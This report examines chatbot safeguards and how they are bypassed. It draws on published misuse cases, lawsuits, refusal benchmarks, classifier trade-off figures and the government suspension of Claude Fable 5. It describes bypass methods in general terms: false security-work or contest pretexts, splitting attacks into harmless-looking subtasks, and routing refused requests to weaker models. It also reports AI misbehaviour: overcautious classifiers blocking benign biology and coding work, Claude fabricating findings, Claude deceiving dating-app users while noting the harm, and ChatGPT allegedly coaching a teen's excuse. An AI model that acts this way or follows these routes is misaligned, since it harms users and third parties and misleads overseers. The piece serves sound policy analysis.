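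Assessing this result takes no specialist knowledge, because the forbidden picture is itself the harm and anyone can see whether the chatbot has produced it. It is less clear whether the case counts as deliberate misuse. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor at Lancaster University, called the instruction completely innocent. If he is right, an ordinary user could come across such images by accident, and Narayanan and colleagues think refusal training is good at preventing accidents. But Mindgard had altered a known template on purpose, and its finding doesn't show how often anyone else would use the same wording.

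OpenAI investigated and added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard's researchers then said they had found other variants that still worked. Mindgard's business is finding ways past AI safeguards, so it benefits from publicity about bypasses and from the impression that a maker's own fixes are not enough. Its claim is still plausible, since fixes for one jailbreak often fail to block similar ones. The number of variants that failed before one succeeded would have shown whether the fix made the attack harder.

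### Accounts, settings and updates

Account monitoring is the safeguard laboratory tests are most likely to miss. According to Brinsa, one company in GAO's test suspended the undercover account, but only after testing ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

A suspension after the plan might still help stop the attack, which would take longer to prepare than to plan. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. GAO's test couldn't measure the value of such referrals because it stopped at the plan and involved no real attacker.

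Product settings such as usage limits also affect how easily users can manipulate a chatbot. GAO's investigators started with free accounts and later paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher limits. Usage limits slow down anyone who needs hundreds of messages, but a monthly fee removes much of that obstacle. Cisco's tests, which left out the filters and instructions of finished products, could not have shown either effect.

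The main drawback of a live test is that nobody can repeat it exactly. A company can change a chatbot's model, system prompt or classifiers without changing the product's name, so two people who type the same words a week apart may be testing different systems. A five-month study such as the Center for Internet Security's may cover several versions of each product. Once testers report a bypass, the company will try to block it, as OpenAI did after Mindgard's finding, so a failed attempt to reproduce the result doesn't show that the original was wrong.

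GAO was right not to publish prompts that had produced attack plans, but outside researchers can't check how much skill the prompts took or whether they still work. GAO did share its findings with the companies on request, according to ABC News, and OpenAI was evidently able to find and grade ChatGPT's answers. An independent laboratory could do the same under a confidentiality agreement if investigators kept full transcripts and recorded the date, subscription and settings of each session. They would have to save these as they went along, since two of the platforms in GAO's test had deleted part of the record by the next day.

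## Recorded misuse and harm after users got round restrictions

GAO's investigators stopped once they had a plan, so their test can't show how often real users get past restrictions or what they do afterwards. Evidence on both comes from studies of users, companies' reports on accounts they closed, and lawsuits. This evidence is patchy, but it shows that much recorded misuse didn't require a jailbreak.

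### What ordinary jailbreakers want

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of jailbreaks shared online. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Five of these got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer forbidden questions about 95% of the time, and one had been online for more than 240 days. Anyone could have copied a working jailbreak in 2023, but the study can't show how many people did, since a shared prompt may have had few users or many.

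Logged conversations come closer to actual use. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded, and collected about a million conversations. Several of the most common jailbreak prompts were meant to produce erotica. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that openly records its users, so the logs are probably poor evidence about criminals.

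*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of UK adults, provides the best figure for how many people try to get round chatbots' restrictions. About a quarter of regular chatbot users said they had tried jailbreaking. Their reasons were curiosity about the limits, entertainment, and wanting information the chatbot had refused to give, all about equally common. Women made up 42% of the chatbot users but only 26% of the jailbreakers, so men were about twice as likely to have tried. The figure doesn't mean that a quarter of conversations contain an attempt, because it counts someone who tried once the same as someone who tries every day.

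The best-known cases of people bypassing restrictions for fun involved company chatbots. In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a large car for one dollar, but the dealer didn't hand over the car. A month later, a customer of the parcel company DPD who couldn't find out where a parcel was got its chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD then switched off the AI part of its chatbot. Both companies were embarrassed, but nobody was hurt. These cases show that a business shouldn't let a chatbot make binding offers, but they don't help estimate the risk from an assistant that helps someone break into a computer.

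### Deceiving the assistant about the purpose

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented serious bypass. In September 2025 the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

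The operators needed a bypass because Claude's training would normally have made it refuse. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and said Claude was helping to test defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, a tactic Glukhov and colleagues had warned about in 2023. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

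Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Claude mainly saved them labour, since they relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools and a state-backed group could presumably have hired more hackers instead. This is consistent with OpenAI's (2025) statement a month earlier that it had found no evidence of its models giving attackers novel offensive capabilities. Even with familiar methods, an attacker who can target 30 organisations at once is more dangerous than one who can manage only three.

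The operators got past the model with a false story, but the campaign went on for so long that account monitoring eventually caught it from the pattern of use. This is roughly what one would expect of layered safeguards.

Google has reported a simpler deception. When Gemini declined to identify weaknesses in a compromised system, the user claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, a legal hacking contest. Google found that Gemini then gave information that could help someone exploit the system. The user kept using the same excuse for several weeks, according to Google. In an earlier report, according to Computer Weekly, Google had seen only a "handful" of low-effort attempts with published jailbreak prompts. Attackers may have moved from copying prompts to inventing plausible excuses, or Google may have become better at noticing such excuses.

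Some criminals evidently find it worthwhile to jailbreak commercial models. In February 2026 Google described underground services, such as Xanthorox, that claim to run on their own model but actually rely on jailbroken commercial ones. Van hamme and Narayanan and colleagues expected serious wrongdoers to prefer a free model with its refusals removed. These sellers' dependence on companies that can close their accounts suggests that such a model is not always the better choice.

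### Misuse that needed no jailbreak

In many other cases the assistant simply complied. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a fake dating service and translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and their Indonesian-speaking staff. OpenAI mentions no jailbreak, and translating a flirtatious message wouldn't normally need one. In isolated cases, users told ChatGPT they worked as scammers, for instance when asking for tax advice. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it relies mainly on what the scammers typed, which it couldn't verify.

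Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. The safeguards' response varied considerably from case to case.

| Case | What Claude or its safeguards did | Whether the user needed a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps with over 4,700 AI characters posing as people | Stayed in character in nearly all sampled exchanges | No |
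| Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts, but refused to name real people as militants | For some requests, which the user reworded |
| Grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | The biology classifier blocked it | Yes; the user's platform began sending refused requests to another company's model |
| Planning of bird flu experiments | Stronger models' classifiers left the user with weaker models | No, on the weaker models |
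| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Wrote it in about an hour | No |
| Extraction of Claude's hidden reasoning to train a rival model | Rejected the vast majority of over 12,000 trial requests | Yes; some trials worked, and the user then repeated those methods on a larger scale |

The clearest failure was on the dating apps, where Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages over two weeks to at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. The developer's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. But in a few of the sampled conversations, including some where users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning and still answered in character, which better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented.

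The biology cases are harder to judge. The poxvirus application was about weakening a virus, a normal aim in vaccine research, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. But they had evaded its ban on users in their countries, and the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell these purposes apart and that it should offer its models' most advanced biology abilities only to vetted users.

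The last case in the table is a real example of repeated attempts overcoming a low success rate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports a similar attempt, which began in July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The immediate victim is the company whose model is targeted, but Anthropic argues that a rival model trained on the extracted outputs may gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

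In several of the hacking cases, it is unclear whether the attackers bypassed the model's restrictions. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked 42 political organisations, media outlets and other targets, and got into at least 14. The hacktivist used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, which gets round restrictions on who may use the product rather than on what the model will say. Anthropic describes the keys at length, but not what the hacktivist told Claude or whether Claude refused anything. Its account of a Russian espionage group also omits these details. The attackers may have jailbroken Claude, or Claude may have treated their requests as ordinary security work.

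### What happened after a refusal

A refusal prevents harm only if the user gives up or does worse without the assistant. In one of OpenAI's cases, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and it refused. The person later used ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own computers, so one chatbot's refusal was unlikely to stop it.

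In the first virus case, Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator of the research platform was back within days. The operator then built a system that sent biology questions to more permissive models, and tested it to make sure that forbidden requests never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator had described the job as a way to reduce wrongful refusals. The case fits FAR.AI's warning that attackers will switch to a weaker model, though the operator had to build and maintain the system to do so. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave much less help than a stronger one would have.

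Refusals may matter even less when people do most of the work. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives set up for a propaganda campaign in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things, but much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for.

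A refusal can also block only the worst part of an operation. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for people who were harassing him. The refusals prevented some AI-written insults, but the harassers could still write their own.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In most of these cases somebody used the assistant against other people, but *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the death of a user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. They also say that he got past its safeguards by giving a harmless reason for his questions, after ChatGPT told him what kind of reason would be acceptable.

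In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the death at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms forbid anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid all users from seeking help with self-harm or bypassing the safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The complaint and the answer are pleadings, written by each side to win the case, so neither establishes what happened.

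The case doesn't fit the distinction between accidental and intentional harm. If the family's account is right, Adam got round the restriction on purpose, but he was also the person it was meant to protect. His doing so deliberately isn't a reason to weaken the restriction, just as people climbing over a bridge's safety barrier isn't a reason to lower it. The excuse he used also looks less like an attack if the product suggested it.

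The breach of terms may matter a great deal to OpenAI's legal liability, but it matters much less to whether ChatGPT was safe for the boy, since terms of use are unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager. OpenAI called his use unforeseeable, but a company that forbids people to get round its safeguards must expect some of them to try. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular outcome.

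The 100 referrals to help don't settle the matter, and neither did the 322 acceptable answers in GAO's test of ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Safeguards can fail this way without the user deceiving the chatbot, so in a record that covers months, some of the harmful answers may have followed a false reason from the user and others may have been faults.

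CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a later lawsuit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. A claim about design doesn't depend on whether the user tricked the chatbot, so the company has to defend how the chatbot treats vulnerable people in general, as well as how it responds to manipulation.

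### The missing denominator

None of this shows how often a bypass leads to harm. Calculating that rate would require the number of harmful bypasses and the number of attempts, and companies publish neither. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases were the most notable and novel it found and "aren't typical misuse".

Even a full list of the cases a company had found would be hard to interpret without knowing what share it catches:

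actual cases = detected cases / share detected

A company that finds 50 cases of misuse has missed about 50 more if it catches half of all cases, and about 4,950 more if it catches 1%. A rise in reported cases could therefore mean more misuse or better detection. GAO's covert test gives a very rough idea of the share of misuse that companies catch. One of the four companies suspended the undercover account, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

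Companies cannot see some misuse. The virus researchers' platform reached Claude through a service that kept no record of conversations. Anthropic can see users write propaganda but has to rely on outside sources to learn whether anyone read it. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest, so a count of articles would greatly overstate the harm.

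Companies also choose what to publish. A report on closed accounts shows that monitoring works, but too many such reports might suggest that the product is dangerous. Some reports also help the company in other disputes. Anthropic, for example, accused several Chinese competitors in its findings about the extraction of Claude's reasoning. The findings may well be accurate, but a company has more reason to publicise such findings than a case in which its own product failed badly.

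Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of extraction, which is mildly encouraging. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, about six months into the nine-month period the report covers, and people trying to misuse it may have had less time or been harder to catch. Without the number of attempts on each model, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to better safeguards.

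We also rarely know what the user would have done without the assistant. Anthropic tries to estimate how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group. The French-speaking hacktivist might have got into two organisations without Claude, or ten, or might never have started. The campaign against the Japanese prime minister is unusual because the operators recorded what they did after a refusal.

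Companies could supply some of the missing figures without revealing how any attack works. They could publish how many attempts they block and how many accounts they close for each kind of misuse. To estimate how much misuse they miss, they could have undercover testers misuse their products, as GAO did, and count how many of the testers' accounts their monitoring flags.

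## What stricter restrictions cost ordinary users

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions strict enough to stop a criminal would also stop a marketing department, so the maker of a useful chatbot has to accept some bypasses. If they are right, a company can reduce bypasses only by refusing more harmless requests. Companies have published enough figures on wrongful refusals to test this at least roughly.

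### The blocking threshold

A classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the company sets the threshold above which it blocks requests. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A better classifier can block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, which changing the threshold alone can't do.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate produces many wrongful refusals. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops about 10 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 500 wrongful refusals for each harmful request stopped. In general,

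wrongful refusals per harmful request stopped = (share of harmless requests blocked × number of harmless requests) / (share of harmful requests caught × number of harmful requests)

The table shows how the result changes if the classifier always catches 99% of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests per million | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Wrongful refusals per harmful request stopped |
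|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 5,000 | about 500 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 500 | about 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 4,995 | about 5 |

Companies don't publish the number of harmful requests they receive, so outsiders can't calculate this ratio for a real product.

In the first example, blocking is worthwhile if one harmful answer does more damage than 500 wrongful refusals. That is plausible for help with a biological weapon but unlikely for a rude poem.

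An average can also understate how many wrongful refusals a stricter threshold adds for each extra harmful request it stops. Suppose a looser setting of the same classifier would catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly block 0.05% of the others. For every million requests, tightening it to the original setting would stop about 0.9 more harmful ones and add 4,500 wrongful refusals. That is about 5,000 wrongful refusals per extra harmful request stopped, ten times the average.

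Wrongful refusals don't affect all users equally. If 5,000 wrongful refusals all came from 10,000 requests about chemistry, people asking about chemistry would be wrongly refused half the time, and everyone else would be unaffected.

### Benchmarks for wrongful refusals

The first benchmarks for wrongful refusals collected harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a program written in Python. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 such prompts, written by hand, and showed that models often refused because of individual words. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

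The classic tests for wrongful refusals are now too easy for many models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic sets "close to saturated", which implies that the models refuse very few of those prompts. The study recorded blocks by the companies' classifiers separately, since a classifier can block a prompt that the model would have answered.

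In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for models that take audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The progress on written prompts has evidently not carried over to every kind of model. System prompts that told models to scrutinise requests made some refuse more, but had little effect on others or even reduced their refusals in certain categories.

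These benchmarks all consist of harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse, so they don't measure how often ordinary users are wrongly refused. A model could refuse a tenth of the prompts in OR-Bench but almost none in everyday use. Only the company running the chatbot can measure the everyday rate, because only it sees the traffic.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

In the first bounty on Anthropic's classifiers, about 3,000 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, but the prototype being tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic had put robustness first and acknowledged that the refusal rate was impractically high. The bounty showed that strong protection was possible, but not that it was possible in a useful product.

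Anthropic then expanded the written list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. It searched for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals, such as adding no more than five percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench. The improved version still stopped about 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

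The 0.38-point increase was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it affected people who asked about chemistry more than others. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but that means the sample was too small to measure it well. The same increase over a million conversations would be 3,800 refusals. This version covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied its improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the wrongful refusal rate was about 1.74%.

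Anthropic described the successor, its two-stage system with a probe, in January 2026. The company had run it for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 requests in a million, including any that really were harmful.

Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the older one counts conversations and comes from a system with different rules. The technical paper has a fairer comparison.

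| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third rather than 87%, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The computing overhead fell much more, to roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model. The improvement in security is less certain, because Anthropic's testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large in the new system's favour would arise by chance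 about 15% of the time.

Still, Anthropic reduced both refusals and costs, with no sign that protection got worse. Inefficient classifiers were therefore responsible for some of the refusals and costs in 2025, and defenders of chatbots are wrong if they mean that preventing a bypass always makes the product less useful. But these results cover a few kinds of weapon, and ordinary users rarely ask about anything close to them. It is harder to avoid refusing legitimate requests in cybersecurity, because programmers routinely discuss software flaws.

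### Fable 5's safety margin

As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% for the weapons classifiers. If every session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to trigger a block, blocks in 5% of sessions would mean blocking about 0.26% of requests. Real blocks are surely more concentrated, since someone who works on software security or biology will trigger the classifiers repeatedly.

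The restrictions affected biologists most. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People who wanted help with a lab result or a symptom often got an answer from a weaker model instead. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports complaints from Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling and others that the switch to a weaker model could happen on a user's first message.

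Programmers complained too. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche said that Fable treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work and downgraded the user. *False Positives*, from it-daily, reports that words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a prompt or project file could trigger a block. This seemed to particularly affect developers of low-level code in Rust, which often needs the keyword "unsafe". Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026).

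Complaints can't establish how common a problem is, because satisfied users have little reason to post, but Anthropic's own account supports these. It divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk requests that could serve attack or defence, and benign uses. Anthropic says it still blocks "a large fraction" of the low-risk group, though it does not consider those requests highly concerning. It lists secure coding and debugging as benign uses, which the classifiers aren't meant to block at all.

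Anthropic defends the restrictions by saying that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Someone at a cybersecurity start-up told TechCrunch that it was better to start strict and "relax the guardrails over time". This is a reasonable argument for temporarily stricter restrictions, provided the company does relax them.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The company also calls this 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software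 flaws, though it still may not write programs that exploit them. The looser rules don't seem to have made the model much easier to break on cybersecurity, since Franco's automated search succeeded on about 1% or less of these requests to both versions.

Some changes to safeguards have increased false positives. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding and debugging. The company also made some previously hidden safeguards visible after a backlash in June. It warned that users could work around visible safeguards more easily, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time.

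Wrongful refusals may encourage jailbreaking. In the survey of UK adults, one of the three main reasons people gave for trying it was that they wanted information a chatbot had refused to give. A company whose chatbot refuses too much may therefore turn some harmless users into jailbreakers, which makes the dangerous ones harder to identify.

### Why wording is not enough

A classifier can't tell a security engineer from a thief who types the same words unless it has other information about them. Security teams often write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw, to help fix it, but an attacker could use the same programs to break in. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the bypass that led to the June 2026 export order got Fable to write proofs of concept. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the findings, said the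 prompts supported defensive work.

Biology has similar cases. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Developing captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, involved isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A sincere request for help with either could look much like preparation for a biological attack or a poisoning.

Anthropic says that legitimate security work differs from harmful security work in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Users can state their authorisation in the prompt, but they can also lie about it, as the group that used Claude for espionage did.

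Honest users may not benefit from explaining themselves. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, and found that invoking legal authority increased refusals. It cites another 2026 study in which explicit authorisation also increased refusals of cybersecurity requests. Meincke and colleagues, by contrast, found that an appeal to authority made models more willing to explain how to make controlled drugs. The studies used different models and prompts, but they suggest that a claim of authority is a poor way to tell honest users from dishonest ones.

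### Verified access

A company can instead check who the user is. In 2025 Anthropic was already giving some users models without its weapons classifiers, after staff had reviewed each organisation's legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber now loosen restrictions for approved security professionals. A similar programme gives approved life scientists access to Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of Fable 5.1.

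Verification can distinguish between users who send identical prompts because it supplies information that the prompts lack. It also lets the company keep a strict threshold for the public with less harm to users, since the people the threshold would hurt most can get access by verifying themselves.

Deciding who qualifies for access is difficult. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to some US organisations. A hospital in Kenya or a student who looks for flaws in free software may have equally good reasons for wanting access and find it much harder to prove them. Admitting more people helps, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more staff to bribe.

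### A weaker model instead of a refusal

Most blocked requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was also a capable model. A wrongful block therefore does less harm, because the user usually still gets a useful answer, and this lets the company block more requests. A threshold that wrongly blocks 5,000 requests may be acceptable if those users get slightly worse answers, though it would be intolerable if they were refused outright.

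The difference between a weaker model and the best one may be small for routine questions, but it matters for the difficult work that people buy the best model to do. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still sent such requests to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the commentator Cremieux fears that Anthropic's approach to biological risk will hold back new treatments. Nobody has measured how much research the restrictions delayed, and some of it could presumably go ahead with Opus.

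Routing also protects the public only if the weaker model is safe to use for the request. An attacker whose request goes to Opus loses only the capabilities that Fable has and Opus lacks. As the weaker models improve, companies will need to restrict them too or accept that the fallback offers less protection. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, have no fallback and fail, according to an Anthropic help page.

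### Removing dangerous knowledge

Verification and routing only work if a company controls access to the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights, so it can't rely on either once people have downloaded them. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, it tried to reduce what the model itself could do. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

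Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which allows an unusually direct comparison. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the model received a finished program with a recently disclosed flaw, its source code and a short hint, and had to exploit the flaw to run code of its choice. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

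Moonshot traced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability partly to security content scattered through its general training data. Removing that content lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate but left it very capable at hacking. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the remaining skill probably came from ordinary programming material, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

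The cuts don't seem to have hurt Kimi K3.1 Pro's general programming much. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, the published comparison with the uncut version covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how the cuts affected other work.

If knowledge is removed from a model, no prompt can recover an ability the model never acquired, and no classifier has to guess what the user intends. But defenders lose the same ability as attackers, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. A blocked ability can be restored to trusted users through verification, but a model that lacks the knowledge can't help anyone until somebody retrains it. If the weights are open, an attacker with enough skill and computing power can retrain it too.

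## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the proposed severity scale

Companies usually deal with a reported bypass themselves, by patching it or disputing that it matters. In June 2026 the US government treated a bypass of Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, and the model was unavailable for almost three weeks as a result. Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

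### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A serious enough bypass of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

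Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable to identify software flaws that it was supposed to refuse to look for. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review it. The NSA replied that it believed Fable's guardrails could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

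The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. That evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

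### The administration's reasons

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's case in a public post. He said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks said Anthropic itself had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything.

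*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Another official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

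Anthropic knew Fable 5 could be jailbroken and said so at launch. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Anthropic's safety document for the model reported that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. But every company that releases a chatbot knows its product can be jailbroken, so none could launch one if a foreseeable jailbreak were enough to block release. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved Fable's release.

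A better argument for the order is that the government can restore a suspended model but can't undo a successful attack on a power grid. On 12 June officials had a warning from a large cloud provider and an opinion from the NSA about a model whose maker described its hacking abilities as exceptional. A short suspension while experts checked the finding could have been reasonable even if the finding turned out to be minor. However, the suspension also hurt security by taking the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws.

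The bypass may not have been the only reason for the suspension. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. A few weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls because a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official says the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, a concern that a patch for the Amazon technique would not have addressed.

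### What the Amazon researchers found

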